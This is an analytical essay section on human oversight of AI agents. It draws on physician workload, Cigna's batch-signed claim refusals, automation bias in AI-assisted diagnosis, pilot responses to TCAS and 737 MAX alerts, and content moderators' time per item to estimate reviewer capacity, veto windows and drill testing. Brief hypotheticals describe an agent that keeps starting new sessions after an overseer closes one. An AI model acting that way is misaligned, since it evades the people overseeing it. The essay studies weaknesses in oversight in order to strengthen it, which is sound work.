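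Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, estimated how much time an American primary care doctor would need to follow the guidelines. They used national survey data to simulate groups of 2,500 adult patients, worked out which services each patient should receive, and multiplied by the time each service takes.

| Work | Hours per day, doctor alone | Doctor's hours per day, with a team |
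| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventive care | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Chronic disease | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute illness | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

The totals depend on rough assumptions. Porter and colleagues had little evidence on how long a visit for a chronic disease takes, so they assumed ten minutes per disease. They also assumed that nurses, dieticians and other colleagues could take over half of that work. The total ranges from 4.5 to 32 hours a day, depending on the assumptions and the number of patients. But a doctor with 2,500 patients and no team would need far more than a normal working day under every assumption they tried.

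The most time-consuming recommendation, counselling for obesity, takes only 72 minutes per patient per year, less than most of the successful trials used. But across all eligible patients, it comes to 4.1 hours a day. Doctors can't follow every recommendation, so they choose among them, and Johansson expects choices made in a hurry and without guidance to be inconsistent and often misguided.

An AI oversight scheme can need more time than overseers have in the same way, if separate policies require plan reviews, written reasons and spot checks. The sample company described earlier had just enough time to read 150 plans and check 150 individual actions. The extra duties in this table are assumed, but they are ordinary. The table also assumes that overseers return 39% of plans, the rate at which Claude Code users reject them.

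| Duty | Items per day | Minutes each | Hours per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read plans | 150 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Check selected actions | 150 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Reread plans after changes | 59 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Write down reasons for verdicts | 300 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Spot-check finished tasks | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 28.0 |

The scheme now needs 28 hours of attentive work, which is 140% of the 20 hours the team has. Unless the company drops a duty or hires more people, the reviewers will decide for themselves what to skip.

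Time needed to treat also has an equivalent, which is the review time it takes to stop one dangerous action:

*Time per fault stopped = minutes per decision ÷ (share of items that are dangerous × catch rate)*

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers catch 5% of those at 12 seconds per action, stopping one takes about 67 hours of review. If reviewers spent three minutes per action and caught 60%, it would take about 83 hours. The slower review would take slightly more time for each dangerous action stopped, but it would stop 12 times as many. Both figures are high because reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless actions, so a company can save far more time by choosing well which actions people review than by rushing them.

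### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Sometimes a doctor signs a decision without reviewing it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, an algorithm called PXDX flagged treatments that didn't match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

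The 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. According to former employees, the doctors never opened the files, so the case is poor evidence about how speed affects judgement. It is good evidence, though, that a rule requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee any human attention.

Cigna also had a financial reason to keep reviews short. Former executives said the usual process for refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PXDX list would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, so handling each one the usual way could have cost more than it saved.

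Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could refuse claims without examining them, but declined to give details. Cigna pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The reviews can still leave patients with the bill. One patient, a doctor, got a $350 blood test covered only after an outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months later.

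Few patients persist that long, and Cigna itself estimated that 5% would appeal. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents in May 2023 noted that about 80% of appealed refusals under the company's Medicare Advantage plans ended in the patient's favour. Those refusals concerned requests made before treatment, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for PXDX could be much lower. Neither Cigna nor its doctors would have learned much about that rate from so few appeals.

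Two Cigna members then sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that the company broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The complaint gives the same 1.2-second figure as ProPublica and describes the system in nearly the same words, so it probably isn't independent evidence of the time spent. Cigna responded that it uses the technology to verify coding.

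### Working with an AI that may be wrong

American, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends that clinicians approve a medical AI system's output before anyone acts on it, as BMJ Future Health (2026) notes. For this to work, according to a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians need time to assess the output, as well as knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

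AI can save reading time without making radiologists less accurate. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. They raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's report on the trial (2026).

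Ordinary screening in the trial used two readings per woman, so a 44% cut in readings would bring the average to about 1.1 without changing the time per reading. The result therefore isn't evidence that radiologists can safely read faster. The trial measured how well radiologists and a working AI did together, but it didn't test whether the radiologists would notice if the AI began to fail.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate, but had scripted its answers to be right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

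The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so they must have rejected its advice 58% of the time, little better than chance. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable.

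Participants in the heart-sound study relied too much on the AI. Time pressure doesn't explain this, because they could replay every recording as often as they liked. The scan and diagnosis experiments, by contrast, changed people's pace and gave them no AI. A hospital that responded to the heart-sound result by doubling the time per case might gain very little.

A common proposal is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Half the participants did so, and in the last block 52% of their final answers were right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided judgements had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. They lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the system, perhaps because of the 96% they had heard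 about at the start.

The test was artificial in some ways. Participants had a recording and a few details but no patient, and the AI went from good to useless within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the picture from a different recording as an extra sign of a fault. The mismatch could have confused people, but participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer saw the same picture and did no worse until that answer appeared. Real failures are often subtler, which would make them harder to notice.

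Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting such failures. A hospital that compared the AI's answers with confirmed diagnoses could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% within a few dozen cases, even if none of its doctors had noticed a problem.

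## How fast pilots and controllers respond to alerts

Aircraft designers often have to record how long they expect a pilot to take to respond to an alert, because a system that tells a pilot to climb must first calculate where the aircraft will be once the pilot has reacted. Investigators can then use radar and flight recorders to compare the assumed response with what pilots did. Hospitals seldom record how long they expect a doctor to spend on an alert.

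Pilots practise for these alerts and have only seconds to act, so their response times don't apply directly to someone reviewing an agent's code. The comparison is most useful for on-the-loop schemes, where an AI system carries on unless a person stops it in time.

### Five seconds to start climbing

Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe TCAS, the cockpit system that is the last safeguard when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS locates nearby aircraft by radio once a second and extends their current paths in a straight line. If this predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The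 pilot carries it out by hand. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend by calculating which would leave more vertical distance between the aircraft when they pass. It assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds, then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

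Under the same assumptions, an aircraft in level flight takes about three seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Each extra second of delay in responding therefore reduces its change in height by 25 feet.

| Warning before predicted collision | Height gained if the pilot starts after 5 seconds | Height gained if the pilot starts after 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
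| 15 seconds | about 210 feet | about 85 feet |
| 35 seconds | about 710 feet | about 585 feet |

Kuchar and Drumm define a near collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. With the shortest warning, five more seconds of delay could therefore turn a safe pass into a near collision.

### What the radar recorded

Kuchar and Drumm report how pilots around Boston responded to climb advisories from TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% responded as the system's design assumed, starting within five seconds and reaching the expected rate of climb. Another 63% moved in the right direction, but later or more gently than that, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

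The 24% is not an estimate of how often pilots make a dangerous mistake, because some of those who went the wrong way probably had good reason. In clear weather, Boston's controllers let pilots keep their distance from other aircraft by eye, for instance when landing on parallel runways. TCAS doesn't detect whether a pilot has the other aircraft in sight, so it may issue an unnecessary advisory. The radar recorded one advisory for every 116 flight hours, roughly ten times the rate around European airports.

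This is still a problem for the design, as a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed. A controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to descend, and moments later TCAS told them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a DHL cargo jet followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided about 35 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

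TCAS can reverse its instructions when a manoeuvre isn't working. It did not do so here because the unit on the Russian jet, which had priority, calculated the aircraft's paths as if its pilots were climbing, and so predicted that the aircraft would miss each other. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later estimated that similar failures to reverse happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. It proposed that TCAS check how the aircraft is moving before relying on the pilot's compliance.

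According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009), that version changed the reversal logic and replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Pilots sometimes responded the wrong way to the old wording, which did not specify whether to adjust the speed up or down. AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009) put this type of advisory at nearly two thirds of all advisories in European airspace.

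### Newer figures, measured two ways

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in a year of European radar data. It first compared each aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. Experts objected that this was unfair, because a pilot who is descending fast when told to climb may be unable to reach the required rate in eight seconds, even with a perfect reaction. The paper therefore added a second method, which allows five seconds to react and then checks whether the aircraft's vertical speed has changed as much as it could have.

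| Response after eight seconds | Required speed only | Allowing time to react |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Most of the "opposite" responses disappear under the second method. A pilot who was climbing fast when told to level off, and is still climbing eight seconds later but more slowly, can count as moving the wrong way under the first method but not under the second. Anyone who measures response times has to define a response first, because the definition can determine whether the same people look reckless or just slow.

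The second method is probably fairer, but even by that measure pilots didn't respond correctly to nearly half of the advisories. They did worst when they had to start a climb or descent. After eight seconds, they followed 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories, compared with more than 60% of instructions to level off. Compliance with climb advisories was also poor at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see each other in time, so being able to see the other aircraft doesn't seem to fully explain the low compliance.

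Thirty-five pilots had not responded to a climb advisory after eight seconds, and none of them had begun to comply four seconds later. Twenty had still done nothing, two had moved the wrong way, and the other 13 advisories had ended. A designer who saw only the average delay might add a few seconds to the assumed response time, which would help pilots who are slow but not those who never respond.

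In experiments too, average compliance can be high even when pilots often don't comply fully. In Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an advisory's duration but complied fully in only 68% of runs.

The radar data can't show why pilots didn't comply. *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association. Pilots said they had not followed 15% of advisories, most often (in 45% of those cases) because they could see the other aircraft. The radar data suggest much lower compliance, perhaps because pilots who respond late or too gently still remember complying. Surveys of overseers may overstate how well they respond to alerts for the same reason.

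### One fault, several alarms

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply into the airflow. Boeing analyzed what would happen if MCAS did this by mistake, but didn't put a number on how fast it assumed pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews that analysis.

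Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, take "immediate action" to counter the force on the controls, and follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric trim (the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down). Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance also used the word "immediate" and treated the extra force as not lasting for any significant time. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how many safeguards the design needed.

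Boeing had tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the trim, so the pilots faced just a moving trim wheel, heavier controls and signs that the nose was dropping. In the two accidents, a faulty sensor reading triggered both MCAS and several alarms. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to work out which of several procedures to carry out first.

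Three crews met this fault, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew noticed the automatic trim and switched it off. They switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again and flew to their destination.
- On the same aircraft's next flight, another crew countered the nose-down movements with the trim switches on the control column. MCAS repeated the movement more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
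- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended. The crew then switched off the electric trim, but the nose was still too far down, and shortly before the crash they seem to have switched it back on. All 157 people on board died.

The crews countered the first movements within seconds, but this didn't remove the cause, and MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped. A response time should therefore run until the person takes the action that removes the danger. In an AI oversight scheme, an overseer who closes one suspicious session within ten seconds has not stopped an agent that keeps starting new ones.

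The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to have makers of other large aircraft do the same, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also recommended that the FAA develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. The remaining recommendations were to set standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require such systems.

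In 2019, US rules required that pilots be able to understand alerts when several occurred together, and that safety analyses consider the warnings pilots would get and the action they would have to take. But FAA guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond correctly, and didn't clearly explain how to account for several alerts at once. The report describes the 2019 rules, so it doesn't establish what a manufacturer must show today.

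### Thirty-five seconds over New York

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board later used flight simulators to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

The accident report includes 15 usable attempts to reach LaGuardia or nearby Teterboro Airport. Pilots who turned back immediately landed successfully in eight of them. They did best on LaGuardia's runway 13, where five of seven attempts succeeded. But these pilots had been fully briefed, so they knew that the engines would fail and not recover, and they knew where to turn.

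The real crew had to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do, so investigators made one simulator run to runway 13 with a 35-second delay before the turn. It failed. A single run is weak evidence, particularly as some immediate turns to the same runway also failed, but the aircraft lost height during the delay that the pilots could not recover. The real aircraft sank from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 in the 40 seconds after its highest point. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

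The 35 seconds were not a generous allowance. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the bird strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. About a minute after the strike, he told air traffic control that they might end up in the river.

The checklist also required more time than the crew had. Airbus had written the three-page list for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where such failures are most likely because aircraft spend most of their time there. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were beyond repair, and the crew never reached the instructions for landing on water. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit from memory, which kept the electrical power and flight protections working. He would not have reached that step if he had followed the checklist in order.

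An emergency procedure for an AI system can fail in the same way. A company might write a ten-step guide to shutting down a misbehaving agent, have an engineer who knows it well complete it in two minutes, and record two minutes as the response time. That test leaves out the time someone busy with other work would take to realise they need the guide.

### Why false alarms did less harm to controllers

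Air traffic controllers also get automatic warnings when two aircraft seem likely to come too close, and many of these are false alarms. Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts, but Wickens and colleagues (2009) found that controllers did not simply ignore a conflict alert that was often wrong.

Controllers were probably protected by not depending on the alert. A controller is already watching both aircraft on a screen and may have told one of them to turn before the alert appears. If the alert comes as a surprise, the controller can quickly check it on the same screen. A false alarm can also be a reasonable warning. Software that extends flight paths in a straight line will predict a collision between a climbing aircraft and one just above it, even if the climbing aircraft is about to level off. An unnecessary alert of this kind doesn't teach the controller that similar alerts are meaningless.

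Someone who approves an agent's actions usually has none of these advantages. The prompt interrupts other work, and checking it may mean reading back through several earlier steps, as with the file called report.csv. I would therefore not use the controllers' record to argue that reviewers can cope with prompts that are nearly all harmless. It better supports letting overseers follow the agent's task as it develops, so that an alert refers to something they already understand. Following the task requires attention for as long as the agent runs, and one person can probably do this for only a few agents.

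### How to test an assumed response time

Suppose the sample company lets its agents delete old files after announcing the deletion and waiting one minute for a veto. This design assumes a response time, even if nobody has written it down. A usable statement of that assumption would be: "In at least 95% of cases, the reviewer on duty will notice a wrong deletion and cancel it within 60 seconds of the announcement." This specifies when timing starts, what counts as a response, the deadline and how often people must meet it. No test could disprove "Reviewers will respond immediately", because it leaves out all of these details.

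The company can then test the assumption with drills, announcing wrong deletions that the software will not carry out. Reviewers should know that drills happen but not when. EUROCONTROL and IATA advise regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots aren't warned about, because this training makes pilots less likely to ignore an advisory. The company should run drills at busy times and at night as well as on quiet afternoons. Some drills should also include the other alerts that the same fault would cause, which Boeing's simulator tests left out.

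Suppose reviewers have 60 seconds to cancel the deletion. In ten drills, nine reviewers try to cancel it, after 20, 22, 25, 25, 28, 30, 35, 40 and 95 seconds, and the tenth never responds. Two of the ten deletions would have gone ahead, even though the nine times average 36 seconds. The company should report the share stopped in time, here 80%, and count the missing response as a failure instead of leaving it out.

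Ten drills are also too few to support a claim of 95%. If every drill succeeds, the number needed to support a claim with 95% confidence is

*Drills = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(share who must respond in time)*

The formula gives 59 drills without a failure for a share of 95%, and 299 for 99%. It treats each drill as an independent sample of real conditions, so 59 drills on the most alert reviewer would be weak evidence about the other three.

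Results from different situations should stay separate. Londner and Moss (2017) warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that models which treat all encounters alike can underestimate the collision risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. Similarly, if day reviewers stop 98% of AI agents' wrong deletions and night reviewers stop 60%, an overall figure of 90% overstates how many are stopped at night, when the agents could do most of their damage.

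The company then has to design for the slow responders. If 95% of reviewers respond within three minutes, a one-minute veto window is too short, and the simplest fix is to wait three. If some people never respond, as with the 35 pilots, a longer wait won't be enough, and the design has to stay safe without them. The software should also check whether someone has dealt with a problem. An agent that reports a fault and carries on as if a person had fixed it would have the same flaw TCAS had at Überlingen.

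Aircraft makers also try to make alerts easier for crews to respond to. Airbus offers one function that reduces advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow the advisories using the autopilot and cockpit guidance. Such help needs testing too, because when Pritchett and Fleming automated the response, pilots complied fully more often overall, but compliance fell sharply for climbs that crossed the other aircraft's altitude. A company that adds a "cancel all" button to its veto screen should therefore run the drills again, including some where only one of the deletions is wrong.

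## Content moderation at seconds per item

Social media moderators decide which posts stay online and may judge hundreds of items in a shift, whereas pilots seldom get a collision alert. Moderation resembles AI oversight more closely than flying does, because moderators check one item after another against written rules. Several moderators have described how long they get for each item.

### The moderator's task

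Moderators work through a queue of items that users or software have flagged. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) gives an account of the job from Christopher Gray, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin for the contractor CPL. For each item, or "ticket", Gray clicked "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing", which puts a warning over a post that breaks no rule but may upset people. Moderators also choose a reason from a long drop-down menu, and an auditor can mark a correct deletion as an error if the reason is wrong.

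Facebook writes very detailed rules to leave moderators as little discretion as possible. In 2017, the Guardian saw more than 100 internal manuals, spreadsheets and flowcharts, according to *Facebook's secret rulebook on sex, terrorism and violence* in The Irish Times. Gray says his training took eight days.

Detailed rules don't help when the context is missing. Gray once deleted a picture of a baby with closed eyes and limp arms, with an adult's foot pressing on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead and marked the deletion as wrong, and the picture went back up. More time with the picture would probably not have settled the question, but knowing who took it might have.

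### Screen time and paid time

The shortest time moderators have reported is "just 10 seconds" per decision. The figure comes from the Guardian's 2017 investigation, and Rappler attributes it to a single source.

Later accounts give times closer to a minute per item. *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (Perrigo, 2022) describes a Nairobi office where the contractor Sama moderated posts from across sub-Saharan Africa. A clock started when a moderator opened an item, and managers compared each person's weekly average with a target of 50 seconds. *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, in The Standard, describes medical reports filed in a Kenyan court that give a limit of 70 seconds, later cut to 50. In that time, a moderator had to read the item, find any violation, make a decision and apply labels.

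Employees told Perrigo that the Nairobi target could vary between 36 and 70 seconds depending on workload and staffing, so it is poor evidence of how long a sound judgement takes.

The last column of this table divides an eight-hour day by the number of items.

| Queue | Target or usual time | Items per day | Time per item over eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dublin, pornography | 30–60 seconds | 600–800 | 36–48 seconds |
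| Dublin, posts from the former Soviet Union | none given | 60–80 | 6–8 minutes |
| The same work after a move to another building | none given | 350 | 82 seconds |
| Nairobi | 50 seconds | about 580 | 50 seconds |

The eight hours in Nairobi were time logged into the moderation software, but in Dublin they were paid time, including breaks. If Gray had an hour of breaks, he had 32 to 42 seconds for each of his 600 to 800 items. Valera Zaicev, who reviewed the posts from the former Soviet Union, had time during his shift to visit Facebook's library, game room or gym, so he averaged less than six minutes looking at each post.

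YouTube says it limits its moderators to five hours of content review a day, according to Digital Trends. The sample company's reviewers are also assumed to have five attentive hours a day. If people are paid for eight hours and review for five, dividing paid time by the number of items overstates the time they spend on each item by 60%.

Facebook wrote in 2018 that "content reviewers aren't required to evaluate any set number of posts". Meta, its parent company, later told Perrigo that it asks contractors to let moderators take as much time as they need. But Perrigo saw performance reviews that measured Sama's moderators against a time target. One Nairobi moderator believed that contractors set the targets themselves to keep Facebook satisfied, which would be consistent with both the company's statements and the reviews.

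An average of 50 seconds per item is too short for moderators to watch long videos in full. Facebook's guidelines told them to approve a video after its first 15 seconds if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and nobody had flagged a specific moment. Fifteen seconds is 0.2% of a two-hour video. Perrigo found long videos from Ethiopia in which incitement to violence came well after the start. One stayed up for at least three months after a campaign group reported it. Perrigo suggests that the 15-second rule might explain such cases, but doesn't show that a moderator applied it to this video. Meta said the rule was meant to avoid wasting time on long videos that didn't appear to break its policies.

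### Three million reports a day

Total volumes give an independent check on these accounts. According to Barrett, users and software reported more than three million items a day on Facebook in 2020, and 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. That comes to 200 items per person per day, or 2.4 minutes each over an eight-hour shift.

The real time per item must be lower, because moderators have days off. If each works five days in seven, those on duty have 280 items each a day. With five hours of reviewing, they can spend about 64 seconds on each item, close to the Nairobi target and the top of Gray's range.

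This is still more than six times the ten seconds reported in 2017. Facebook had 4,500 moderators then, and if they had received three million items a day, the same calculation would give them about 19 seconds per item, though the number of reports in 2017 may have been different. Ten seconds was also what moderators "often" had, which isn't an average. A moderator who spends ten seconds on each of eight obvious items and four and a half minutes on each of two difficult ones averages just over a minute.

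The inputs are also rough. Software may settle some of the three million reports without a person, leaving more time for the rest, but the 15,000 moderators also handle Instagram, which would reduce the time available. Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators, which would raise the average from about one minute to two if the volume stayed the same.

### How often moderators are wrong

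Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted in 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. Barrett calculates that at three million posts a day, this would mean 300,000 mistakes. ProPublica found a much higher rate in 2017, when Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 of 49 cases. But those cases came from readers who already thought Facebook had got them wrong, so they are weak evidence of the error rate for ordinary decisions.

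Companies measure accuracy by having a second person audit some of the verdicts. Facebook generally set its sites a target of 98%, while Sama's moderators had a target of 84%. These audits measure agreement with the auditor, who may also be wrong. Clifford Jeudy, a former moderator in Tampa, estimates that he got two thirds of his "errors" overturned by disputing them. At that rate, an initial score of 94% would rise to 98%. Gray and a colleague say they lost their jobs in Dublin because their scores had slipped to the mid-90s, so a correction of that size could have saved their jobs.

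Zaicev says his work got worse when his target rose from 60–80 items a day to 350, and that moderators under such pressure typically leave up posts that should perhaps come down. This is plausible, but the move also ended his daily contact with Facebook's own experts, and his new supervisors didn't know the region's slurs or terrorist groups. It's also unclear from his account whether hurried moderators get worse at recognising violations or just become readier to click "ignore". An experiment could distinguish the two by having similar moderators review the same posts at different speeds and counting wrong removals and wrong approvals separately.

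A single accuracy score doesn't show that difference. If 10% of the items in a queue break the rules, a moderator who clicks "ignore" every time is right 90% of the time and beats the Nairobi target without catching any violations. Accuracy targets for AI overseers have the same problem, and it is worse when nearly every item is harmless.

### What appeals leave out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish figures on moderation and to let users contest decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' appeal systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users can also appeal to dispute bodies independent of the platforms, which reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned 52%.

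As with Cigna's refusals, the reversal rate probably overstates how often the original decisions were wrong. The reversals also miss any mistakes that nobody appeals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 8% of the others do, the platform will receive 102 appeals. If it decides them all correctly, it will reverse 30 removals. The reversal rate is then 29%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong, and 70 mistakes remain uncorrected.

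Appeals are even less informative about harmful posts that stay up. The person who posted one has no reason to appeal, so somebody else has to report it and then contest the platform's refusal to act. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, accepts such cases (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed that had left reported hate speech up, and 83% of those made by TikTok, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*.

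The same article reports more than 7,300 default rulings in cases where platforms sent no material to review. These rulings aren't evidence that the original decisions were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, so even an independent reviewer with plenty of time often can't check those decisions.

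The platforms' own figures look far better, partly because they measure something else. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items under its EU reporting. For the second half of the year, it said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. The second figure covers only cases where TikTok acted. Hate speech that it wrongly left up doesn't lower the figure, which can therefore be high even if TikTok loses most disputes about what it leaves up.

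Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals in a quarter at under 0.1% of all content, most of which no one would consider removing. If a platform removed 1% of its posts and a tenth of those removals were mistakes, it would wrongly remove 0.1% of all content. The figure is therefore compatible with the error rate that Zuckerberg admitted in 2018.

### Handing first decisions to AI

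Large platforms now let software make most first decisions to remove content. According to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them using automated detection. Software can detect a post and still leave the decision to a person. A clearer figure comes from the EU, where TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in late 2025.

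At Meta, language models now handle about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, and the company plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times reported these figures, which are taken here from The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta are also cutting staff, with hundreds of job losses in Ireland and Spain.

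People still write the rules, train and test the systems, and make what Meta (2026) calls "the highest risk and most critical decisions", such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

Meta says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If people are wrong in one case out of ten, the systems would make 261,000 mistakes a day across three million items, instead of 300,000. If the people in the comparison had about a minute per item, the results don't show how the systems would compare with someone who had five minutes.

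Rushed decisions may also affect the models directly, since, according to The Decoder, Meta trains them on human reviewers' past verdicts. If those reviewers tended to miss violations late in long videos, a model could learn to do the same. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes testing each system against the company's most experienced reviewers before it makes real decisions. This should help if those reviewers get more than a minute per item.

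AI can also catch problems that are hard to see one item at a time. In one of Meta's tests, a system stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits. Each would have looked harmless to a person reviewing the account, much as the file report.csv did to someone approving a single action.

Some Meta employees are much less positive. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), a summary of a Guardian report, they describe "skeleton teams" and AI systems that remove legitimate posts, particularly in languages other than English. This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's test results, because the average can improve while results in smaller languages get worse.

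A monitoring group called Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The count doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, and it may have grown partly because more people had heard of the group.

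### The queue that is left

When AI handles the easy items, the remaining ones take reviewers longer on average. Suppose a queue has 800 easy items that take 20 seconds each and 200 hard ones that take three minutes each. If AI handles 90% of the easy items, the average review time per remaining item rises from 52 seconds to about 134 seconds.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy items | 800 | 80 |
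| Hard items | 200 | 200 |
| Total review time | 14.4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Average time per item | 52 seconds | 134 seconds |

The number of items falls by 72%, but the work falls by only 28%. If a manager cut the staff by 72% and kept the old average of 52 seconds, each hard item would get about 65 seconds, roughly a third of the time required.

The times in this example are invented, but real queues differ by at least as much. Zaicev's first target of 60 to 80 items a day, for posts that needed careful reading in several languages, was about a tenth of Gray's.

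Meta's plans only partly fit this pattern. The company wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, but also to handle scams and drug sales, which aren't all easy cases because offenders keep changing their methods. The average time human reviewers spend per item will rise less than in the example if AI takes a substantial share of the hard cases, and will rise more if its mistakes lead to many complicated appeals.

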